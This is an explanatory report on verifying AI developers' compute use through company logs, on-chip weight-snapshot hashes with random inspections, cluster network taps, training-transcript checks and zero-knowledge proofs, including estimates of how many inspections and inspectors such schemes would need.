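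A classification mistake does more harm here than in an ordinary search. If the test labels training as inference, inspectors subtract those hours as permitted work and underestimate the remainder. A corrupted reference recording could cause the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* to make this mistake without raising an alarm. Inspectors who argue by elimination therefore need to estimate how often the test misses training and add the missed hours to those nobody has verified.

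### Logs of everything a company runs

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, proposed a register of this kind for leading AI companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors would have to verify that the chips they can see did what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips. A log can help auditors check what the visible chips did, but not whether the company has others.

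*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out the details a week later. Each company would keep a database of all its chip-hours. Each entry would record who ran the job, when, on what type of chip, and with what model or code and what data. If a research job started other jobs or AI agents, its entry would also link to them. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs by whether they helped make its models more capable. It would also estimate how much of its chip fleet was idle.

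The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In one invented example, 64% of compute goes to improving the models' capabilities and 19% to serving customers, while 7% is idle.

Converting to a common unit can introduce errors of its own. If half the fleet is rated 10% too low, the total is 5% too low. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the conversion rates so that others can at least check them against the chips' specifications.

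Each report would also describe a random sample of projects that the company says did not improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest about 30, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 5% of the compute in this category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have about a 79% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 1% were, the chance would fall to 26%. But if the mislabelling continued through a year of fortnightly reports, at least one such project would almost certainly appear, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

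Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They are particularly worried about work on chips outside the log and about capability research that the company labels as something else. Both could happen without deliberate lying, as staff learned which descriptions kept the reported share low. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under this pressure. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they add that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

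If the 6% error is a share of all the compute in the log, it could hide large training runs. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, it would come to about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP over a year, enough for seven runs above the EU's threshold but not for one at the American threshold of 10^26. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s in clusters suitable for training leading models. Several companies share these chips, but in a single fleet of that size, a 6% error would equal 72,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks and 9 × 10^26 in a year, enough for 90 runs at the EU threshold or nine at the American one.

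The scheme still has some use for its purpose, which is to limit the share of compute that companies spend on improving their models. Dean and Larsen discuss a cap of 15%. With an error of six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. That would make a slowdown weaker but wouldn't cancel it.

An earlier proposal from the same organisation, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), would make the shares easier to check. It suggests requiring companies to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the customers were real and that the company did not train on the results. They would not have to judge the purpose of every research job, but the other 30% of a large fleet would still be enough for many large training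 runs.

A compute threshold applies to individual models, so an auditor enforcing one needs much greater precision than these schemes offer. For the fleet of 1.2 million chips, the error would have to fall from 6% to less than 0.07% before the auditor could use a year's log to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP. A group of 3,200 chips, about one in every 375 in the fleet, could complete such a run in 90 days.

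## Records kept on the chip and inspections by sample

A company's own log cannot easily rule out a secret run on one chip in every 375. In 2023, Shavit proposed that each chip instead keep a small record of its own work, and that inspectors read the records of randomly chosen chips. A large run occupies so many chips that even a modest sample will probably include one of them, so the inspectors would not have to account for every chip-hour.

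### What the chip would record

While a large model trains, each chip's memory holds a slice of the model's weights, called a shard, containing millions or billions of values. These weights change with every update, so at any moment the memory contains values the run recently produced.

Shavit wants the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath anything the operator installs, to copy the shard of weights occasionally. At a random moment, the firmware briefly pauses the chip's work and sends a copy, called the weight snapshot, to the host computer, which saves it in the operator's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint produced by a publicly known function, and stores the hash where the operator can't alter it.

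The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the operator's model stays secret. But it commits the operator to one snapshot, because finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. If an auditor later asks for the snapshot behind a hash, the operator has to produce the original.

A common type of hash takes 32 bytes. At one snapshot every ten days, five years of hashes would fill less than 6 kilobytes per chip. This record would lose no detail with age, unlike the monitoring data that cloud companies merge and delete. The snapshots themselves are much larger. If they averaged 10 gigabytes each, 100,000 chips would produce about 36 petabytes a year, and the operator would have to keep them until the auditor had finished.

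Shavit suggests two places to store the hash. The chip can keep it in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits data centres with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with a secret key, send it to a server that the auditor trusts, and wait for a receipt before resuming work.

The timing of snapshots has to be random because an operator who knew when the next one was due could swap in the weights of a harmless model just beforehand. In Shavit's design, the firmware has the same tiny chance of taking a snapshot at every tick of the chip's clock, so the operator can't predict the next snapshot from the time since the last one.

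If a chip takes an average of f snapshots a day, the chance that it has taken none after t days is e^(−f × t). Shavit's examples use 0.1 snapshots a day. At that rate, a chip in constant use has a 10% chance of holding at least one snapshot after a day, 50% after a week and 95% after 30 days.

### Why one snapshot can be enough

An auditor can learn almost nothing from a shard alone, not even how many other shards the model had. A shard is useful as evidence because its exact contents are so unlikely. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a shard of a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 possible states. Training produced this particular state because the developer used certain data, in a certain order, with certain settings.

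The operator therefore has to explain each snapshot with a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate weights that led to it, and the auditor has to test whether the transcript is genuine. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run had used when the firmware took the snapshot, so a single snapshot taken past the threshold proves that the run crossed it. That snapshot can come from any chip in the run, because all the chips were working on the same model. To hide the run, an operator would have to conceal or falsify the records on every chip.

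The operator also has to explain snapshots from small runs, since the auditor can't tell from a shard whether it belonged to a large model or a small one. A company that runs thousands of experiments would need to keep transcripts for every experiment its sampled chips had recorded.

### What an inspector would do

The operator first reports the hashes from its chips, together with hashes of the matching transcripts. The auditor waits for this report before choosing which chips to examine from a register of chips and their owners. An inspector can visit the data centre, or the operator can remove any sensitive storage and send the servers to a neutral site. Shavit expects security-conscious operators to prefer sending the servers.

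The inspector checks that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, which shows that the operator still has that chip and has not resold it. The inspector then reads the stored hashes and compares them with the operator's report. Finally, the inspector looks for signs of tampering with the chip or its logging.

Shavit considers remote reports from the chips good enough for most operators. He includes physical inspections because an operator with enough money and skill who has a chip for years can defeat its electronic protections. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if the manufacturer has sealed it in tamper-evident packaging. An operator running a forbidden job would have to leave an accurate record on each chip or tamper with it, and either could reveal the run if the auditor picked that chip for inspection.

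### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates the number of inspections as

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

Some of these letters had other meanings in the earlier formulas.

| Symbol | Meaning here | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each inspection period | To be calculated |
| p | Chance of catching the run that the auditor wants | 90% |
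| H | Compute threshold | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100 at 10^15 per second) |
| T | Days the run spends performing H operations beyond the threshold | 365 |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of an inspection period in days | 30 |

The formula starts with the chance that a single inspection exposes the run. Performing H operations in T days takes at least H / (a × T) chips, or 314 in the example. Dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part, which is 0.314%. The chip must also hold a snapshot, which has a chance of 1 − e^(−f × Tm), or 95%, after one inspection period. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.298% for one inspection.

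The chance that all n inspections fail is 0.99702ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be no more than 10%, which requires n to be at least the ratio of the two logarithms. That ratio is 770.7, so the auditor needs 771 inspections. The final factor spreads them over the run's T / Tm inspection periods, about 12, which comes to roughly 64 chips a month.

Shavit's table gives the same 771 inspections a year, along with figures for other fleets and larger runs:

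| Compute threshold | H100s needed to perform it in a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 412,000 | Run not possible in a year | 58 |

For a given threshold, the auditor inspects a nearly constant share of the fleet each year, about 0.8% in the top row. This is far less work than an argument by elimination, which would require accounting for more than 99% of the chip time on the same 100,000 chips.

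An operator gains very little by using fewer chips for longer. A run on half the chips is half as likely to show up in any one inspection, but it lasts through twice as many inspection periods. Shavit finds that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time doesn't help the operator either. Each chip is less likely to hold a snapshot, but the run uses more chips, so the expected total stays the same, at about 11,500 snapshots from beyond the threshold in the example.

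The formula assumes that training uses every chip at its full 16-bit speed. This is usually cautious, since a less efficient run occupies more chips and is easier to find. At 40% utilisation, 308 inspections a year would be enough. But a run using 8-bit numbers at 60% utilisation would exceed the assumed speed by a fifth, so the auditor would need about 925 inspections a year.

The figures can be much better for an auditor who arrives after the run has ended. Take the 90-day run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP from the earlier examples, which used 6,400 chips, and suppose it was hidden in a fleet of 100,000. The run crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP halfway through and continues for another 45 days. By the end, 99% of the 6,400 chips hold a snapshot from those 45 days, and inspecting 36 random chips from the fleet gives a 90% chance of finding one. The auditor could do this a year later if the operator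 still had the chips. If the operator had scrapped or sold them, the auditor would need copies of the hashes on a separate server.

### Runs just above the threshold

Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because a run that goes only slightly over leaves few incriminating snapshots. With enough inspections for a 90% chance of catching a run at twice the threshold, the chance for smaller and larger runs is approximately:

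| Size of the run | Chance of detection within 30 days of its end |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the threshold | 21% |
| 1.5 times | 68% |
| 2 times | 90% |
| 3 times | 99% |

These chances keep rising if the inspections continue, because the hashes stay on the chips.

Shavit argues that failing to detect a training run that exceeds the compute limit by less than a factor of two may not matter much, since models improve slowly with extra compute. Under the relationship that Kaplan and colleagues found, doubling the compute lowers a model's loss by only about 3%. This argument is reasonable for an agreement meant to prevent a leap in capability, but less satisfactory for a law with a fixed threshold. Under the EU's rules, a developer at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as one at 2 × 10^25.

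Halving the target would close this gap, but it would take about 1,540 inspections a year and also flag some lawful runs.

### Inspectors for the whole world

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to one run. If the operator in the example supplied only a tenth of the chips, 771 inspections of its fleet would have about a 21% chance of exposing the run. Shavit is particularly concerned about governments that could force companies to take part. He proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they had a single owner.

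He estimated that with a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP beyond the threshold would require roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

When a run uses only a small share of the stock, the formula simplifies to about 2.4 times the number of runs of size H that the whole stock could complete in a year at full speed. The number of inspections therefore depends on the chips' total computing power, regardless of how many chips there are. Shavit's stock was equivalent to 30 million H100s.

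The research group Epoch AI put the actual stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, counting chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch's estimated growth rate, 3.3-fold a year. If that rate has held, the stock is now about 45 million and would have passed Shavit's 30 million around August.

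| World stock in H100-equivalents | Inspections a year | Inspectors at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million (January 2026) | 116,000 | 116 |
| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 232,000 | 232 |
| 45 million (projected, December 2026) | 347,000 | 347 |
| 148 million (projected, December 2027) | 1.14 million | 1,140 |

Epoch's range for the growth rate, 2.7 to 4.1, implies a present stock of 37 to 55 million and about 290 to 420 inspectors. Other evidence points to rapid growth. In November, Epoch AI reported that shipments of Google's TPUs through the chip company Broadcom had doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

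An inspectorate of about 350 people is still realistic, but its workload doubles every seven months if the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. At the American threshold of 10^26, about 34 inspectors could cover the present stock. Shavit expects the most concerning runs to be near the largest size of the day, and these would remain easy to catch with few samples. Focusing on those runs would require governments to raise the threshold as the stock grew, even though developers need less compute every year for the same capability.

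The estimate also covers only the people who examine chips. Others would have to check the transcripts, on computers that both sides trusted.

### The cost of pausing

Because the chips in a training run work in step, all of them may have to wait while one takes a snapshot. With 6,400 chips and 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the run would pause 640 times a day, or once every two and a quarter minutes. If each pause lasted a second, the developer would lose about 0.7% of its training time. With 100,000 chips, the run would pause 10,000 times a day, and the developer would lose nearly 12%.

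Shavit thinks operators would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one, so a scheme for the largest clusters would need shorter or fewer pauses. With one snapshot every 100 days, the loss on 100,000 chips would fall to about 1%. But the chance that a chip holds a snapshot after 30 days would drop from 95% to 26%, and by Shavit's formula the auditor would need about 2,830 inspections a year instead of 771. That figure is somewhat too high for a year-long run, where chips have longer to collect a snapshot.

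### Obstacles

The largest practical obstacle is the chips that companies already own. In 2023, Shavit wrote that there were hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features. Manufacturers might not be able to add these features later, and governments might not be able to find the chips. There are now millions. If every chip sold from today took snapshots and total computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the existing chips would make up 30% of it after one year and 9% after two.

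But their absolute number matters more than their share, because even a small fraction of the old chips could train many models above 10^25 FLOP without the auditor's knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that owners may have to replace insecure chips, which would be enormously expensive. For chips that lack the right hardware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching a separate processor that has it to manage the logging.

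The firmware also has to locate the weights. Training programs arrange a chip's memory in different ways, and the weights share it with training data and intermediate results. An operator could point the firmware to the wrong region. Shavit proposes saving the compiled program along with the snapshot, so that an auditor can compare it with the source code and work out what was in each region. This exposes the source code unless the two sides find a way to do the comparison confidentially. Alternatively, a trusted server would have to approve every program before the chip would run it, much as Apple approves apps for the iPhone. That would be more reliable but would give whoever controlled the server a veto over all the work done on the chips.

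AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, that has no weights to record. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell this work from training. He would therefore exempt some chips, including those used for teaching and small-scale research. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the operator had agreed to have monitored, and the auditor would press to monitor a larger share of the chips over time.

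The classifiers described earlier might narrow this gap, but they do worse on disguised training, and an exempted chip is where an operator would disguise it. Shavit also suggests limiting the connections between exempted chips so that they can't take part in large runs. Chips that serve a finished model are easier to handle, because the auditor can take snapshots of the model's weights too and check where they came from.

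The chip must also run the right firmware. A chip can reject any firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature, and the manufacturer can promise to sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming chips. But operators may still have older signed versions without logging, so the chip must block downgrades to them. It must also report when it received the new version. Otherwise, an operator could train for months on the old one and update the day before an inspection.

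All this depends on trusting the manufacturer, which writes the firmware and could leave a hidden way to turn off the logging. This may be the hardest obstacle when states inspect each other, since American inspectors would have little reason to trust Huawei's firmware and Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust Nvidia's. Publishing the design of the chip's security components would help, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt one such open design, called Caliptra. The auditor would still need to know that the chip in the server matched the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing a scan of the physical chip with its blueprint among the unsolved research problems.

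Physical inspection is also an incomplete defence against tampering. An operator who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false records with it. Some methods of extracting keys rely on measuring the chip's electrical behaviour and may leave no damage for an inspector to find.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that features built into AI chips could eventually give the most complete view of what the chips do, but that operators could probably get around them until there is substantial progress on these problems. It also examines sensors and network taps outside the chip, some of which would work with chips already in use.

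### What chip makers have built

The closest existing product is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and renters of its data-centre chips. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as optional, and said that its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The customer installs a software agent on each server to send readings to Nvidia's cloud. When Nvidia announced the service's general release in May 2026, it said the service monitors power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the state of the links between chips, among other things.

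The service keeps data on the chips for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Settings* page, though the customer can change the period. An auditor with access to a year of readings could see when a cluster was busy and estimate how much computation it did. Whether the readings could also separate training from inference depends on how often the agent takes them and how much detail the service retains.

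Fleet Intelligence does not record weights, and an auditor could not identify the model from its readings. The customer also controls the server the agent runs on, so the auditor would need some other assurance that nobody had switched the agent off or altered its readings.

The service includes one component that Shavit's scheme needs. Once a day or on demand, Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can produce signed measurements that show whether their firmware is genuine and unmodified. Earlier chips such as the H100 can't do this. If Nvidia wrote firmware that takes snapshots, an auditor could use these measurements to confirm that a chip was running it, but Nvidia's current firmware takes none. According to the release notes on Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* page, the service's ordinary monitoring now covers older chips such as the A100, and customers can request an inventory report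 digitally signed by Nvidia.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the purpose is to verify where the chips are and who has them. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there, which resembles the first step of Shavit's inspection.

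The service currently covers just over 100,000 chips. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a mid-2026 estimate of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres, so the service covers around 0.5% of them. Extending it to every Nvidia chip would still leave out chips from Google, Amazon and other makers, which Epoch estimates supply up to 40% of the world's AI computing power.

### What legislators have asked for

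American legislators have concentrated on smuggling. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required exported AI chips to include location verification within 180 days of the act becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would also require manufacturers to report credible signs that chips had gone to forbidden buyers, and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

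The act is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. The current version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had earlier objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

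Neither mechanism would record what the chips had computed. Location records could help build the register of owners that Shavit's auditor uses to pick chips to inspect. But the act would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest developers train their models.

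## Whether the records can be believed

Shavit's chips would keep reliable fingerprints of weight snapshots, but the operator would still have to explain each snapshot, and the explanation could be false. An operator can also hand over other accurate readings and explain them falsely, for example by claiming that the chips spent three months generating synthetic data. Some records can themselves be false. An operator can alter a record after making it, for example by deleting a large job from the scheduler's database when an investigation begins, or create a false one from the start, such as a monitoring log that shows chips as idle while they train a model.

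Fixing one of these problems often does nothing for the others. Later alteration of the records is by far the easiest to prevent, but only if someone acts before the audit.

### Hash commitments

The hashes that Shavit proposes for weight snapshots would work for any record. To make a hash commitment, an operator gives a file's hash to the auditor or publishes it with a date. If the operator later hands over a file that matches the hash, the auditor knows that the file existed on that date.

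An operator can also commit to a large set of records with one hash. Its software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the operator reveal one record later and prove that it belonged to the set. For a billion records, the proof needs about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

Companies that own their data centres have records with no outside copy, but they could make those records more credible at little expense by lodging a hash of their job records every night. They could not then change earlier records without causing a mismatch with the lodged hashes. A hash lodged a year after a run shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was lodged, so a rule has to require hashes from the beginning, before the auditor has any reason for suspicion.

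A commitment prevents later changes to a record, whether or not the record is true. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that a developer who produces all the commitments could invent a consistent set for a computation that never happened. The false record may still help an auditor, because the operator can't revise it when a bill or a former employee contradicts it. But the auditor can't tell from the hash alone whether the record is false, or whether the operator has honestly explained an accurate reading.

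### Re-running parts of a training run

One way to test an explanation came from research on stolen models. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model and not copied it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which data it used at each step, and a hash of those data. Together with the data, these records form a training transcript. The developer deposits or timestamps its proof so that nobody else can claim to have published it first.

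The auditor first checks the initial weights. If the developer says it drew them at random, the auditor tests statistically whether they fit the claimed distribution. If the developer started from an existing model, it must supply a proof for that model too. The auditor then measures how far the weights moved between consecutive saved copies, picks the intervals with the largest changes, and repeats the training steps in them. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because genuine updates tend to be small and a forger's errors should be easier to detect in large ones.

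Re-running training rarely reproduces the weights exactly, even when the developer is honest. Chips round their results, and they can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. The auditor therefore accepts any difference below a limit set in advance for the model, the chips and the length of the interval. The limit must be loose enough for honest developers to pass, but loosening it also makes records easier to forge.

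Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the developer saves the weights every 1,000. Re-running the five largest intervals takes 5% of the original computation, which would cost about €1.4 million for the €28 million run in the earlier examples. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the 100 saved copies take up about 20 terabytes, and anything else the training program needs to restart takes additional space. The developer can keep its data private until the auditor chooses the intervals, and then has to reveal only the data used in those.

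Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a proof would take at least as much computation as training the model. However, several research teams later produced forgeries that defeated the original scheme, according to Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The forgers exploited the freedom the scheme gave them over starting weights and data, and the fact that an auditor can practically re-run only a small share of a transcript.

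The argument about cost was also less useful for regulation than for ownership disputes. A thief gains little from a forgery that costs as much as training the model, but a company hiding a large run has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more to disguise it.

### Testing the training data

Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer has to show which data produced the model, and the proof has to be reliable even if the developer is willing to spend more on forging it than it spent on training. This is close to what Shavit's chip scheme needs, because the amount of data and the size of the model together determine the training compute.

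They remove most of the forger's freedom by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data in advance. Before training, the developer's software hashes every item in the dataset and combines the results into a seed:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number program turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the items. Changing one character anywhere in the dataset changes both completely. The developer has to fix the data before it knows what the weights will be when the model reaches each item, so it can't design data to push the weights in a chosen direction.

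The auditor still has to check that the developer really used these data. Re-running everything would be too expensive, so Choi and colleagues rely on the fact that a language model is briefly unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. The auditor measures this advantage for each item by comparing the model's error on it with the model's average error on text held out of training. If the transcript is genuine, the advantage should jump in the first copy saved after the model trained on that item.

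The same effect gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed text the developer skipped. The auditor finds the jump size that 10% of held-out text falls below. Skipped text should behave like held-out text, so about 10% of it should also fall below that size. If 4% of the claimed text falls below it, the developer skipped at most 4/10, or 40%, of the claimed text. The true share could be much lower, so a high limit is a reason to re-run that interval but does not prove the claim false.

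In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving the weights every 1,000 steps. They also tested published Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The jump appeared at the right place in both, and was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. Pythia's developers had not fixed the seed in this way, but they had published the order of the data. An auditor could therefore apply the memory test to an old run if its developer had kept good records, but the seed protects only runs whose developers planned for it.

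The researchers then simulated false transcripts. When they presented two separate runs as one, the weights jumped at the join and the model's memory of earlier text abruptly disappeared. When they left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the claimed data, the test could distinguish each case from honest training by checking only 1% of the text.

This test did not detect undisclosed extra data, because the auditor can't check for text it doesn't have. But adding 50% more text of the same kind in one interval, or 5% more of a different kind, moved the weights unusually far, and re-running the interval confirmed the problem. The method can miss modest additions confined to a few intervals. This gap is serious for a rule about dangerous data but small for a compute threshold, because adding 50% to one of 18 equal intervals raises the total compute by less than 3%.

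The new tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, which would cost some €360,000 for the €28 million run, excluding any re-running. But the GPT-2 experiment used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than the EU's threshold. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the protocol withstands every attack. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training and nobody can hash them beforehand. The auditor has to see the weights, code and data, although the developer could submit only hashes at first and later supply the files on a secure cluster.

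### Recording a cluster's traffic

The operator produces all the evidence in a transcript, so an auditor needs evidence from another source to expose a record that was false from the start. Two designs from 2026 would get this evidence from the network cables.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for all traffic between an AI cluster and the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends the auditor only the hashes. The operator stores the traffic so that it can answer if the auditor later asks what data a hash came from. The gateway also overwrites unused parts of each data packet and releases packets on a schedule, which makes it hard to smuggle out information in the packets or their timing.

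Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Optical splitters, simple glass parts that copy a light signal, let the operator see everything the auditor's device sends and check that it consists only of correct hashes. An auditor could guess unusually short messages by hashing every likely phrase and looking for matches, so Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing about 100 packets together, which makes guessing impractical.

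By one estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips that generates 200 million tokens a second would produce 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year if it sent each token in its own 200-byte message. The hashes would take up another 200 petabytes. The disks for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This excludes spare copies and the servers to run the disks. But the assumptions are otherwise pessimistic, and hashing 150 packets at a time would reduce the hashes to little more than one petabyte.

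The design is meant for clusters that serve users. If the declared requests account for all the traffic and nearly all the chips' time, the operator had no capacity left for a large training run. The operator would also have to get the hidden run's model out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, an operator of 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits per second of data in the answers sent to users, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in under three days. The operator could do this because the auditor has to tolerate small differences when re-running the answers. Exact re-runs would remove most of this capacity to hide data.

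### From the network cable to a verdict

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* extends this idea to a full audit between rival states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the paper as a working draft.

When a user sends a request to a chatbot, the request enters a guarded group of servers through a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a simple device on the cable, hashes the passing data without interpreting them. Both sides receive and date the hashes. The operator checks the hashes against its own copy of the traffic, stores the data, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which request.

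Months later, the auditor picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a sealed set of computers inside the operator's building. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the model's weights, and details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together. At least three separate computer systems take part, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party.

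Each system reassembles the request and answer, checks that they match the hashes, and reruns the request through the model. Fast commercial chips can do the rerun even if nobody trusts them, because they receive only the inputs, not the answer the operator claimed. A smaller trusted device compares their output with that answer. The systems then check whether the work was training or inference and whether the rules allowed that model and use. If their results match, they release a short verdict that both sides can read, while the request, answer and weights stay in the building.

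Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable, as it does for Shavit's chip inspections. After 3,000 checks without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the work was falsely declared, however large the fleet. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 0.79% of a year's chip time at 40% utilisation, so about 380 checks would have a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. With 1.2 million chips, the auditor would need about 4,500 checks. The method works only if each check covers a random slice of chip time and the operator has to account for idle chips as well as busy ones.

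Training clusters are harder to monitor this way because the tap would have to surround the whole cluster or record the much heavier traffic between chips. Cankaya expects that recording this internal traffic would be practical only for random samples, and engineers are still testing whether ordinary optical splitters work at these speeds.

Many of the parts exist, but nobody has built either complete system. Stock exchanges already use commercial taps to record trading, and researchers built a device in 2020 that cleans packets at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues have a software simulation of the gateway that handles about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya has separately shown that software can reproduce a small language model's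 calculations exactly, including the rounding, if the operator logs the right details.

Cankaya's target cost for the full system is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The design also relies on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The sealed computers are needed to process the operator's secret data. A zero-knowledge proof would make them unnecessary. It is a mathematical certificate that a specified computation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without learning the private inputs. For training, it could show that a developer performed an update on the data and weights it had committed to.

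Checking such a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it is extremely slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that existing systems first translate the model's arithmetic into whole-number operations, which AI chips perform inefficiently. These systems must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. A single chip can handle it only because the software processes the layers one at a time.

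| What the proof covers | Model size | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing 2,048 tokens once | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes on one A100 |
| One fine-tuning step that changes only a small set of added weights | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes on one A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
| The main calculations in a test on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds on one A100 |
| One full training step, in a proposed design | 405 billion | About 7 hours on 1,024 chips (estimate) |

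At 1,000 times the cost of training, proving every step of the €28 million run would cost €28 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose proving only a random sample. The developer would first commit to its data, starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, it would commit to intermediate results at every step, while taps recorded the traffic between servers. The auditor would then choose steps or parts of steps, and the developer would have to prove that its declared procedure produced both the committed results and the recorded traffic.

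The first proof would cover one training step on data chosen by the auditor, to show that the declared procedure works on the real machines. Later proofs would include a running total of FLOP and show that it stayed below a declared maximum. If the scheme worked, a developer could prove that a run stayed below a compute threshold without revealing the model's design.

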